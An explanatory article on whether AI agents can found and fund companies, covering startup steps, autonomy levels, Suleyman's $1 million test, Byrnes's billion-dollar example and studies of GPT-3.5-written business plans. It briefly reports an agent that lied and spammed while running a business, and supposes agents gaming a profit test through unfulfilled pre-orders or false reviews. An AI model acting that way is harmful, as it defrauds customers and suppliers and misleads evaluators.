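# Can AI systems write a business plan, raise capital and run a company on their own?

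## What does writing a business plan and raising capital involve?

Founding a company means finding something people will pay for, working out how to supply it for less than they pay, and setting up a legal entity that can sell it, hold money and sign contracts. A business plan is a document that sets out what the company will sell, to whom, at what cost, and how it will make money. Many founders also raise capital by selling part of the company to investors, and they spend that money to keep the company running until sales cover its costs.

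Until recently only people did this work, but AI developers now build systems that can do parts of it. A few writers have proposed the whole job as a test of machine intelligence. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes a 2023 proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to test whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The whole job includes some very different kinds of work.

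### From an idea to a registered company

Ruth, an invented founder, used to manage a restaurant. She wants to sell a small sensor that texts the owner when a fridge warms up overnight. The table lists her steps from the idea to her first investment. The times are rough guesses for a company of this size.

| Step | What Ruth produces | Whom she must convince | When she learns whether she did it well |
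|---|---|---|---|
| Find a customer problem | Notes from thirty interviews | Herself | Within days, though polite answers mislead |
| Test demand | A web page with a price, and some paid trials | Restaurant owners | Weeks for first orders, months for renewals |
| Cost the product | A spreadsheet | Herself, later an investor | At once for the arithmetic, months for the assumptions |
| Write the plan | A document, from one page to several dozen | Partners, lenders, investors | Hours for clarity, a year or more for the forecasts |
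| Register the company | Registration papers, a tax number, a bank account | A registry, a tax office, a bank | Days or weeks, with a clear yes or no |
| Approach investors | Slides, a list of names, introductions | Someone who will vouch for her, then one investor | Weeks, often through silence |
| Answer questions | Meetings and follow-up notes | The investor's partners | Days or weeks after each meeting |
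| Pass due diligence | Contracts, accounts, names of referees | The investor's staff and lawyers | Weeks |
| Agree a valuation | A summary of terms | The investor | Days for a deal, years for whether the price was fair |
| Sign | A contract and a bank transfer | The investor, and any co-owners | Days for the money, years for the company |

Researchers judging AI systems can cheaply compare hundreds of business plans for clarity, because a reader can mark a plan in an afternoon. They would have to wait two years to learn whether restaurants will still be paying for the sensor then.

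Founders do research before writing the plan because it may show that they should drop the idea. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning says in its course on starting a business that early research lets a founder test the concept, then adjust or reject it before spending much money. A deposit from a potential customer is better evidence than an interview alone, since a business owner who complains about spoiled fish may still refuse to spend money on preventing it.

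Ruth also has to work out her costs and income. Suppose each sensor costs $40 to build and ship, the data connection costs $3 a month, and she charges $15 a month. Each sensor then brings in $12 a month after its running cost and pays back its $40 during the fourth month. If salaries, rent and software come to $30,000 a month, she needs 2,500 working sensors to cover them ($30,000 ÷ $12). Building and shipping that many costs $100,000. Investors call the direct cost of making the product the "cost of goods sold" and the speed at which the company spends its cash the "burn rate", according to the glossary of the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator. Ruth can use a spreadsheet to check the division, but not to check her guess about how many restaurants will cancel after the first winter, and the company's survival depends on that guess.

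The usual American template for a business plan comes from the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency. SBA's *An Effective Business Plan Can Plot the Course for Small Business Success* (2023) lists the sections of a traditional plan, including a market analysis, a description of the management, a sales strategy, a funding request and financial projections. The same article offers a lean version, typically one page, which SBA says a founder can write in as little as an hour. In an older SBA template, the writer has to convince the reader that the product is needed. A plan therefore makes the founder check that the pieces fit together and also persuades other people, which it can do well even when its forecasts are wrong.

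Registration is the step with the clearest feedback. The ten-step list that Lumen Learning reproduces from the SBA includes choosing a legal structure, registering, getting tax numbers, applying for licences and opening a bank account. The licences and taxes that apply depend on where the business is located, according to the SBA's *Pick your business location*. The list puts funding before registration, which suits a founder who borrows or uses savings. Ruth plans to sell shares in her company, so she has to register it first. The law assigns duties to named people at registration and again at signing.

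### From the first approach to the investor's money

Ruth could try to grow from sales alone. Y Combinator, an American company that trains and funds young firms, argues in *A Guide to Seed Fundraising* that reaching profit usually takes more money than founders have, and that most startups would die without outside funding. The first outside funding is called "seed" money. It may come from angel investors, who are wealthy individuals investing their own money, or from venture capital firms, which invest money they manage for others.

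*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400 US companies ever get venture capital. Researchers have documented this route to funding best, largely through that paper's survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary with the same title dates the responses to between November 2015 and March 2016. The responses describe how investors chose companies before founders could hand the work of raising capital to a language model, so they are a fair baseline but a poor guide to current habits.

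For each investment, a firm looked at roughly 100 companies. It met the managers of about 25, discussed about eight at a meeting of partners and began formal checks on about four. It made 1.7 offers, on average, for every deal that closed. Over 30% of deals came through the investors' professional networks, another 20% through other investors, and almost 30% from the firm's own searching. Only 10% began with the company's management contacting the firm. Even a very good email from Ruth to an investor who doesn't know her is therefore at a disadvantage to a mediocre introduction from a friend.

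When Ruth gets her meeting, much of what the investors assess is Ruth herself. In the survey, 95% of firms named the management team as an important factor and 47% named it as the most important, against 37% for all the business factors together (product, market, business model and industry). Among early-stage investors, 53% put the team first. Financial projections take up much of a founder's time, but 31% of early-stage investors did not forecast cash flows at all, and 48% said they often made gut decisions. These are investors' own accounts of how they choose, which may not be accurate, but Gompers and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which angel investors responded more strongly to information about the founders than to signs of commercial progress.

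Due diligence comes next. The SEC describes it as a review of a company's legal and financial disclosures, in which investors may use a checklist, request records and question the managers. In Ruth's case, someone will phone the trial restaurants, read the supplier contract, check that she owns the sensor's design and ask her former employer about her. Early-stage firms in the survey spent 81 hours per deal on due diligence on average, called eight references and took 73 days to close. The averages for all firms were 118 hours, ten references and 83 days.

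An investor who is satisfied sends a term sheet, a short summary of the conditions for the money. Its central number is the valuation, the price that both sides put on the whole company. Suppose Ruth and the investor agree that the company is worth $4 million before the money arrives (the "pre-money" valuation) and the investor pays in $1 million. The company is then worth $5 million (the "post-money" valuation, which StartEngine's *Private Market Glossary* defines as the pre-money figure plus the capital raised). The investor's share is

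$1 million ÷ ($4 million + $1 million) = 20%.

Ruth holds all 8 million of the company's shares, which are worth 50 cents each at the $4 million valuation. The company creates 2 million new shares and sells them to the investor for $1 million, so the investor owns 2 million of the 10 million shares. Ruth has sold none of her own, but her holding has fallen from 100% to 80%, which investors call dilution. If a later round sells another 20% of the company in the same way, Ruth drops to 64% and the first investor to 16%. It matters whether a valuation is from before or after the investment, because if the $4 million had been the value *after* it, the same $1 million would have bought 25%.

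The $4 million is a negotiated price, and the company has received only $1 million in cash. Whether the price was sensible will become clear over several years, if the company survives.

Very young companies often postpone setting a share price by using a SAFE, or Simple Agreement for Future Equity. The investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. Walker (2025), in *YC's Post-Money SAFE Changed How Pre-Seed Fundraising Works*, finds that the vast majority of the earliest deals use one version of this contract, which states a cap on the post-money valuation so that the founder can easily work out the investor's share. In the worked example in Y Combinator's *The SAFE*, selling 15% of the company for $1 million implies a cap of about $6.7 million. Founders spend weeks persuading investors before they prepare and sign the contract, which takes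 about two minutes with Y Combinator's online tool.

### AI agents and how they act

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It could write Ruth's plan, but it could not send it to anyone. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so it can take actions and respond to their results. The tools might be a web browser, an email account, a spreadsheet and a company bank card.

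Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It supplies the tools, the memory, the reminders and the limits. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from the developer of the Claude models, uses the word in much the same sense. A course page at the University of Virginia lays out the loop inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the same loop would serve for Ruth's errands:

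1. The harness sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model replies with plain text or with a request to use a tool, for instance to email a restaurant.
3. If the reply contains a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record (say, that the email bounced).
4. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, which may now look for another address. When a reply contains no request, the loop stops.

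A company runs continuously, but an agent's loop ends, so someone, or a timer in the harness, has to start it again each morning. The record also grows, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses for long jobs keep task lists and progress files that the agent can reread. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes several such designs. When an agent forgets a supplier's price in week three, the fault may lie with the model or with the notes that the harness kept. Anthropic adds that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. A poor result with an old harness can therefore understate what the same model could do with a newer one.

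### Four levels of autonomy

Autonomy here means the share of decisions and actions that the agent carries out without a person choosing, correcting or completing them. Scales for it are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea remote control, and on through the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "approver" both signs off on important actions and rescues the agent when it gets stuck. In founding a company those two roles come apart, because a refusal before a contract goes out costs little and a rescue afterwards may come too late. Four levels fit the work better:

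1. **The AI drafts and a person acts.** The agent writes the slides and the emails. Ruth sends them, meets the investors and signs.
2. **The AI acts and a person approves.** The agent picks investors, writes to them and proposes terms, but each important step waits for Ruth's consent.
3. **The AI acts and a person steps in when it fails.** The agent runs the whole round. Ruth hears about it when the bank rejects a form or an investor insists on speaking to a human being.
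4. **No person takes part.** The agent chooses the business, persuades the investor and receives the money, and nobody chooses, corrects or completes anything along the way.

Any of these cases could produce the headline "An AI raised $1 million." In the drafting case, the investor may have backed Ruth after three dinners and barely glanced at the slides. Investors place a lot of weight on the team, so money raised with a founder in the room is evidence about the founder at least as much as about the software. Only the fourth case would show that investors will fund an agent with no person involved. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which would rule out that case for now. But one scale in the survey defines full autonomy as performing *all* tasks without oversight, which is much more demanding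 than getting through one funding round.

The level can also differ from step to step. An agent might do the market research unsupervised but leave every signature to Ruth. Y Combinator, for example, has a tool that lets an AI agent draft a SAFE and send it to an investor. Because sending can't be undone, the suggested instructions forbid the agent to send anything until the founder has seen the exact terms and explicitly confirmed them. Without that instruction, the same model with the same tool could send the contract without asking.

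Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that asks permission at every step, or a weak one that runs unattended and does the job badly. They also warn that users can get bored and start approving whatever appears on the screen. In one of their examples, an agent that earns revenue on its own carries similar risks to one that needs only a user's click of approval, even though the two have different formal levels of autonomy.

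One proposed way to measure how much help an agent needs is to run it on a task first without help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it reaches a set standard. The agent's level is the least help it needs to reach that standard. This would work for the market research and the spreadsheet, but it works badly for fundraising, because once an investor has turned Ruth's company down, a second attempt is no longer the same test. For real funding rounds, the best substitute is a log of who chose the investors, who wrote and sent each message, who answered the questions and who signed.

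## Is founding a company a good test of general intelligence?

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the $1 million test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in June 2025 that AI was nowhere near being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Both examples come up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

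AI companies define AGI in different ways, and some of the definitions involve money. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and Google's as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It also describes leaked documents from Microsoft and OpenAI that required ChatGPT to generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare AGI. OpenAI could earn that much from a popular product whose users still do most of the thinking, so the threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as a measure of the software's intelligence.

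### Suleyman's $1 million test

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposes a replacement for Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought language models were already close to passing Turing's test, and that their conversation showed little about what they could get done. His test would give an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person could still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

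Suleyman's test doesn't cover raising capital, because the AI starts with the money. Ruth, the invented founder with the fridge sensor, has to persuade an investor before she has much to spend. A pass would be evidence that the AI can run a business while a person approves the big decisions, but it wouldn't show whether anyone would have invested.

Suleyman writes that he wants to know whether a machine can have a meaningful effect on the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". He calls a system that passes his test "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between today's AI and AGI. Some of the criticism therefore applies more to the newspaper headlines than to what he proposed. For instance, the technology site Hackaday objected that most of us aren't intelligent by that measure either, and Suleyman could agree without weakening his proposal.

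He also claims, though, that an AI able to pass could help win elections and run infrastructure, which are very different tasks from selling a product online. Older AI systems give reason to doubt that success at one task would carry over to the others. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) recalls that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not apply its skill to any other problem until people had substantially reprogrammed it. Developers aiming for the $1 million could likewise build an agent around one kind of online shop. The comparison is loose because language models are far more general than Deep Blue, but a single pass would still only show success in one market.

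In 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this could be "as little as two years away", which Fortune reported more firmly as a prediction that AI would pass the test within two years. A reader commenting on the proposal in June 2023 suspected that it would always be two years away. Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), notes on a December 2025 interview, reports that Suleyman again expected AI to pass within two years.

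Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quotes Suleyman asking whether an agent can deliver a tenfold return on $100,000. As quoted there, this later version of the test is looser because it doesn't mention a retail website or a product. The original wording is also unclear about whether "make $1 million" means sales or profit. An AI that sold 20,000 gadgets at $50 each would take in $1 million, but if each gadget cost $55 to make, ship and advertise, the AI would spend $1.1 million and lose its whole $100,000.

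### Byrnes's example and the replies to it

Byrnes brought up the billion-dollar company while explaining why he did not count language models as AGI. He asked readers to imagine people who were like current AI systems. Each could do some narrow part of founding or running a company, but an intelligent non-human being, such as an angel, would have to repeatedly step in to assign them tasks and keep the larger project on track. Real people have built businesses and gone to the moon without such help, and Byrnes argued that AGIs would not need people's help either.

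In this analogy, the missing ability is connecting the tasks. Ruth's agent might write a good sales email and a good supplier contract, but somebody still has to notice in March that restaurants are cancelling, work out that the batteries are failing in the cold, and stop the sales campaign until the supplier fixes them. If Ruth has to do that, she plays the angel's role in the analogy. Byrnes expects that language models will never manage whole projects like this, but that a different type of AI eventually will.

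One commenter called building a billion-dollar business an insane standard for AGI, since very few people can do it and even they take years. If an AI could do it on demand, the commenter would wonder whether it was already a weak form of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a summary of the case that current systems already qualify, includes a more general version of the objection: "A definition that excludes essentially all humans is not a definition of general intelligence."

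Byrnes replied that he had meant the company as an example of something AI could not yet do, not as a definition. He had linked to his loose definition in the previous sentence. He had deliberately picked a task so far out of reach that nobody would dispute that AI couldn't do it. He wrote that many people who work with language models look at the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, and wonder what could be left once AI can answer them. He wanted to jolt them into seeing how much was left.

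The commenter agreed that exams miss an important ability, figuring out things one doesn't already know, but objected that founding a billion-dollar company is too hard a test of it. A genius who reads an explanation of basic calculus might work out how to solve a differential equation. An average person would not, although both can figure things out to some extent. Most people would also fail to build a billion-dollar company, so the test shows that AI has a lot of room to improve, which is all Byrnes claimed for it, but it can't show how far current AI is from an ordinary person.

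Another commenter doubted the analogy, pointing out that almost everyone with a job has a manager who assigns tasks and keeps the larger project on track, so perhaps most people need an angel too. Byrnes partly agreed, but thought that this need can reflect motivation as well as ability. He argued that nearly everyone carries out projects on their own that were well beyond the language models of the time. He added that about 10% of American workers are self-employed, citing what he called a "random website". Another commenter listed long projects that people manage without close supervision, such as writing a novel, finishing a PhD, saving for retirement and bringing up children.

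I think the everyday projects are the stronger argument. A hairdresser who has kept her customers, managed her accounts and paid her rent for ten years will never have $1 billion in revenue, but she has done what Byrnes finds missing in AI. She is also a fairer comparison because so many people are like her.

### How often able people succeed

We learn most from a machine's failure on a test when capable people nearly always pass it. Most people with a driving licence can park a car, so a robot that can't park one has a clear deficit. New businesses succeed less reliably, and their success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, roughly four in five new workplaces are still open after one year and roughly half after five. Gompers and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one US company in 400 raises venture capital, although most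 of the others never try. Even fewer companies reach $1 billion a year in revenue.

None of these figures gives the chance that a capable founder would pass Suleyman's test. Suppose it is 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, we need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

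That means 59 attempts, which would take $5.9 million in starting money at $100,000 each. A researcher who runs the test once and sees the AI fail learns very little, because an able human founder would fail 19 times out of 20.

We can put a number on "very little". Suppose an agent is either as able as those founders, with a 5% chance of passing, or has no real business ability and a 1% chance of passing by luck, and that we consider the two equally likely before the test. After one failure, the probability that the agent is able falls from 50% to 49% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99)). After one success, it rises to 83% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01)). A pass is therefore much better evidence than a failure, as long as we know it was the only attempt.

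Even 59 attempts would not reliably distinguish the two agents if the pass mark were a single success, because the agent with no ability would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. The success rate distinguishes them far better. Over 1,000 attempts, the able agent should succeed about 50 times and the other about ten.

### When many agents try at once

Suppose that 1,000 developers each enter an agent, and that none of the agents has any business ability. If each agent has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. The chance that none passes is about one in 23,000. The developers whose agents passed can truthfully announce that their AI turned $100,000 into $1 million, and the others have no reason to announce anything.

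The 1,000 agents started with $100 million between them. If the losers lost everything, the group has only the ten winners' $10 million left, a 90% loss that someone who read only the ten announcements would not see.

The simplest check is to have the winners try again. If each has a 1% chance, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the ten passes a second time. Requiring developers to register every attempt before it began would also help. In a comment under Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), Kenny Easwaran defends Suleyman's proposal as a sign of whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, because anything that can *reliably* turn $100,000 into $1 million will quickly gain wealth and power. This is a good defence, but it only applies to systems that succeed repeatedly.

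People can rarely found 1,000 companies at once, but a developer can copy an agent as many times as the budget allows. This is one case of a wider problem with using human tests on AI, which Ernest Davis raises in a discussion for the OECD. Using such tests means assuming that whoever takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. If Ruth makes $1 million from her sensors, we can safely assume that she can follow a conversation and remember what she promised a customer last week, but we can't safely assume this of an AI agent with the same sales.

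There may also be successes that nobody hears about. Another commenter on the Language Log post said that anyone who built a system able to pass would be stupid to release it, though a different commenter thought a success would probably be obvious. If the first is right, the lack of a confirmed pass is weaker evidence that AI can't pass than it seems.

### Other ways to end up with $1 million

An agent can also reach the target by gambling. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million pays off one time in ten, since a 10% chance of $1 million is worth $100,000. A gambler with no business ability would therefore pass twice as often as the able founders in the example above. Suleyman's original rule about a retail website rules out casinos, but the agent could still gamble everything on one novelty product. A commenter on his proposal pointed to fashion and gag gifts, where almost everything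 fails but a hit can make a huge amount of money.

The test also becomes much easier without its original time limit of a few months. Hackaday suggested that a spreadsheet script could eventually reach $1 million by picking mutual funds. At a steady return of 7% a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to grow tenfold, so the original limit rules this out.

An agent starts with more than money. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that received $350, a working iPhone app with 61 users, a bank account, an email address and its own computer. Over 24 hours it brought in no new revenue, while the model took in 320.7 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). If such an agent made a profit, somebody would have to decide whether to subtract its computing bill. A human founder's equivalent is her own unpaid time, which Suleyman's test doesn't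 count either.

Publicity can bring in money that the business itself would never have earned. Metatrends claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has already shown that Suleyman's test can be passed. The researcher Andy Ayrey released the agent in 2024 to post jokes and argue on the social network X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen liked it enough to send it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The agent then promoted a "meme coin", a digital currency whose price depends mostly on attention, and its digital wallet came to be worth more than $1 million.

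A twentyfold return is more than enough under the loosest version of the rules, but it doesn't pass the 2023 version, because the agent designed no product, dealt with no manufacturer and ran no shop. Its fame as an AI also helped it get the grant, and presumably helped the coin. Luck is very hard to rule out, since this is one winner among an unknown number of chatbots and coins. A promoter of AI investment is also a poor judge of the result. To remove the effect of buyers' curiosity about AI, a tester could sell the goods under an ordinary brand without telling buyers that an AI runs the shop, although that raises questions about honesty.

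Another problem is human help that nobody reports. Suleyman allows approvals, but an approval can be a major contribution. If an agent proposes twenty products and its owner approves the only one that would have sold, the owner has made the most important decision in the business. Counting the owner's interventions wouldn't reveal how much the owner helped, because there was only one.

Byrnes's rule of no human intervention is stricter but also needs interpreting. Another reader of his post asked how much of the surrounding world counts when people build companies "from scratch", since founders rely on knowledge and institutions that took generations to build. Ruth uses a bank, pays a lawyer and buys parts from a factory. An agent should be able to do the same, so a designer it finds and pays $300 is part of its business. But if the agent's owner notices that the design infringes a trademark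 and stops the order, the owner has intervened.

The last way to reach the target is to cheat. An agent could advertise a gadget, take $1 million in advance orders and never have the gadget made. Its bank balance would be high on the day of the test, but the refund claims would arrive a month later. False reviews, hidden fees and unpaid suppliers can also raise a balance for a while. Bottleneck Labs says in the headline of its report that its agent lied and spammed, and that agent still lost money. The scorer would need to wait until customers had had time to complain, then check how the agent had earned the remaining money.

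Adams and colleagues warn that researchers who specify the agent, task and environment loosely may get a convincing demonstration that others can hardly repeat. Stricter rules on attempts, costs, helpers and refunds would make Suleyman's test much easier to repeat. But the test would still take place in a real market, which changes from one attempt to the next. If one agent has already sold 20,000 fridge sensors, for example, the next agent can't have the same customers.

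### Nilsson's test on ordinary jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a different economic test in 2005. In his "employment test", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress would be the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) give a sample of 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide, roofer's helper, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. The sample doesn't include company founder, and the closest job is probably lodging manager.

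Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied that people do all of those jobs, so human-level AI should too. But no single person does them all, and requiring an AI to do every job would invite the objection that Byrnes met. Nilsson's test largely avoids that objection for two reasons. It gives partial credit by scoring the fraction of jobs an AI can do. He also wanted general systems that could learn any of the jobs, as a person can, and in the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argues against building a separate machine for each one.

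Ordinary jobs are also much easier to score. Suppose a competent paralegal prepares a given file acceptably 90% of the time. Two attempts then give a 99% chance of at least one success, whereas the founders need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. The result arrives within days, and an AI that fails repeatedly really is worse than the paralegal. Luck also matters less, because a system that gets one file right by guessing is unlikely to do so across hundreds of files and dozens of jobs.

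Later proposals also test AI on ordinary work. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have an AI do a job without revealing that it is an AI, and count a pass if the employer hires it. He would set the threshold for "transformative AI" at 50% of jobs, weighted by money. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that a judge design several days of work on a computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The AI passes if it does as well as a skilled person. The AI isn't given the task in advance, because Ng worries that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions.

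| Proposal | What the AI would have to do | Help from people | Could people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Make $1 million from $100,000 by selling online, within months | A person approves steps and signs | A few, and not reliably |
| Byrnes (meant only as an example) | Found a company and reach $1 billion a year in revenue | None | Almost nobody |
| Nilsson | Do as many ordinary jobs as possible | Teaching, as for a new employee | Many people for each job, nobody for all of them |
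| Mann | Win employers over in jobs worth half the total, without revealing that it is an AI | Not specified | Many people for each job |
| Ng | Learn and do an unseen computer job over several days | Training and feedback | Skilled workers |

Part of the score on Nilsson's list measures robotics, which is a drawback for judging language models. A program without a body can't wash dishes or carry roof tiles, however well it reasons. Ng avoids this problem by keeping all the work on a computer.

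Job tests also leave out self-direction, which the business tests include. An employee usually knows what the job is, and Ng's judge would set the task and give feedback along the way. Ruth has to decide for herself what to work on, stick with it for months, and change course when customers behave unexpectedly. This was the point of the angels. A test of general ability should include some self-direction, but that doesn't require a company with $1 billion in revenue or a tenfold profit.

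A small, dull business would be enough for the test, because ordinary people keep such businesses going. If about 80% of new workplaces stay open for a year, two attempts give a 96% chance that at least one survives. An AI that failed ten times in a row with similar resources would clearly be doing worse than people. The test would have to measure sales as well as survival, because a shop with enough cash can stay open for a year without selling much.

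## Can AI write a business plan as good as a founder's?

A business plan is a piece of writing, so it was one of the first parts of founding a company that language models could attempt. By early 2024, people with investing experience had rated an older model's plans slightly above founders' plans. Nobody built companies from the AI's plans, though, and a plan's rating may have little to do with how the business turns out.

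### Ten founders' plans against GPT-3.5

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) took its human-written plans from a European startup accelerator. The accelerator accepted 27 of the 309 applications it received in 2021 and 2022, and offered each startup €30,000, office space and mentoring. The researchers excluded applications that were incomplete, in the local language or of unusual length, then picked five accepted and five rejected plans at random.

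Each application described a problem, a solution, a market and a strategy for reaching customers. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem and asked it to write the other three parts. Ruth, for example, would have done her thirty interviews and decided that the problem was worth solving before she supplied the paragraph about restaurants losing food when a fridge fails overnight. The model would then have to come up with a product and a way to sell it. The experiment therefore tests how well AI completes a plan, but not whether it can find a customer problem.

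To keep the lengths similar, the researchers also made shorter and longer versions of the AI's plans and picked whichever was closest in length to the founder's. Their prompt for a longer version asked for details that venture capitalists would want, including some about the team. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 only the problem section, so it would have had to invent most of these details. Investors doing due diligence would catch a founder who had invented a head of engineering, but the people rating the plans had no way to check such details.

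The raters were 250 Americans from an online survey panel who had experience in angel investing, venture capital or private equity. On average they had made fewer than four investments. Each rater read ten plans and saw either the founder's or the AI's version of each, chosen at random and unlabeled. The researchers had used a language model to correct the founders' spelling and grammar so that typos would not lower their ratings.

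| What raters were asked | Founders' average | Difference for AI plans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, in standard deviations | −0.07 | +0.14 | 0.03 |
| Accept it into the accelerator? | 57% | +5 points | 2 |
| Want an introduction? | 51% | +3 points | 2 |
| Likelihood of investing, from 0 to 100 | 46.7 | +2.6 | 0.9 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty from sampling, and the true difference usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The AI's lead in the overall score is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then with a lead of 0.14 standard deviations, a randomly chosen rating of an AI plan is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a founder's plan about 54% of the time.

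Most of the lead came from two of the five criteria. The AI's plans scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on both writing quality and the execution plan, but only 0.09 higher on investment potential and 0.07 on viability. The difference on innovation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Correcting the typos evidently did not remove the AI's advantage in writing. Many of the founders were presumably writing in a second language, and the AI's smoother prose may have raised its other scores too.

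The AI's plans beat the five plans that the accelerator had rejected by 0.29 standard deviations, but had no lead over the five it had accepted. *Need a Business Plan?*, an article from Ketkar's business school, Texas McCombs, says AI can write plans "as well as or better than humans can", but the "better" comes from the comparison with the rejected plans.

The 2,500 ratings covered only ten business ideas, and another ten might have given a different result. The raters were also fairly generous. The averages imply that they would have accepted roughly half of the founders' plans that the accelerator had rejected. But they scored the accepted founders' plans 0.55 standard deviations above the rejected ones, so their judgement wasn't random.

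Csaszar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because it was the only model at the time that could take in such long prompts. That model is now several generations old, so the experiment is best read as a record of what earlier AI could do. A 2026 model connected to a search engine could look up rivals' prices and check its own arithmetic, and would probably get better ratings. It still wouldn't have access to what the restaurant owners had told Ruth unless she gave it her notes.

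### Does AI rate plans the way investors do?

In their second study, Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to grade 138 text-only plans from a business school's startup competition. Three to five venture capitalists and angel investors had scored each plan. The prompt asked the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist. The model first listed strengths and weaknesses under ten headings, then named the two strongest and two weakest, and finally scored each heading. The researchers ran this three times and averaged the results.

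The model's overall scores correlated with the investors' average at 0.52 (standard error 0.08), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The match was about as good for plans that entrants submitted after the model's training data ended, so the model was probably not just repeating things it had read about those companies.

A correlation of 0.52 may sound low, but investors don't agree with each other very well either. The agreement between individual investors was only 0.25, against 0.51 between the model and the investors' average on the same measure. This comparison flatters the model, because averaging about four judges cancels out some of their personal quirks. If any two judges correlate at 0.25, one extra judge should correlate with the average of four others at about

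0.25 ÷ √((1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.38.

A second panel of four judges should correlate with the first panel at about

(4 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.57.

By this estimate, GPT-3.5 predicted the panel's verdict better than one additional investor would have, and nearly as well as four would have. An investor with a thousand plans to read could reasonably use its predictions for a first sort. But the panel's verdict is only an opinion about which companies will do well, and the study did not track how the companies did.

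The match was closest on financials (0.57) and the description of the team (0.46), and weakest on the product (0.24) and innovation (0.21). This may be because a model can detect that a forecast has no line for salaries, but judging whether an idea is new requires knowing what everyone else is trying. The investors may also have disagreed more with each other about innovation, which would give the model less consistent scores to match.

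### Clarify Capital's survey of pitch decks

In 2023, Clarify Capital, a firm that helps business owners get financing, surveyed 250 investors and 250 business owners about pitch decks, the slides that founders show to investors. GPT-4 wrote some of the decks, and the others were human-written decks that had already raised money. Respondents did not know that AI was involved. Clarify's *GPT-4 Outperforms Humans in Pitch Deck Effectiveness Among Investors and Business Owners* reports that 80% found the GPT-4 decks convincing, against 39% for the human decks, and that one in five would invest $10,000 or more.

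Fortune (2023) reported that 20% of investors had "pledged" over $10,000, but Clarify claimed only that respondents "would invest" that much. Half of the respondents were business owners. Clarify's methodology describes a survey with no payments, contracts or companies taking in money, so there is no evidence that anyone committed funds.

People say they would invest far more often than they actually do. Depending on the industry, 34% to 37% of Clarify's respondents were willing to invest after seeing a GPT-4 deck, and 11% to 16% after seeing a human one. *Only 0.2 Percent of Pitch Decks Lead to Funding* (Walker, 2026) describes 4,500 decks that led to 11 investments, or about one in 400. Clarify's human decks were unusually good, since they had all raised money, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The raters in the accelerator experiment were just as optimistic, putting their chance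 of investing in a typical founder's plan at 47 out of 100. Such answers may still be useful for comparing two versions of a plan, but not for forecasting funding.

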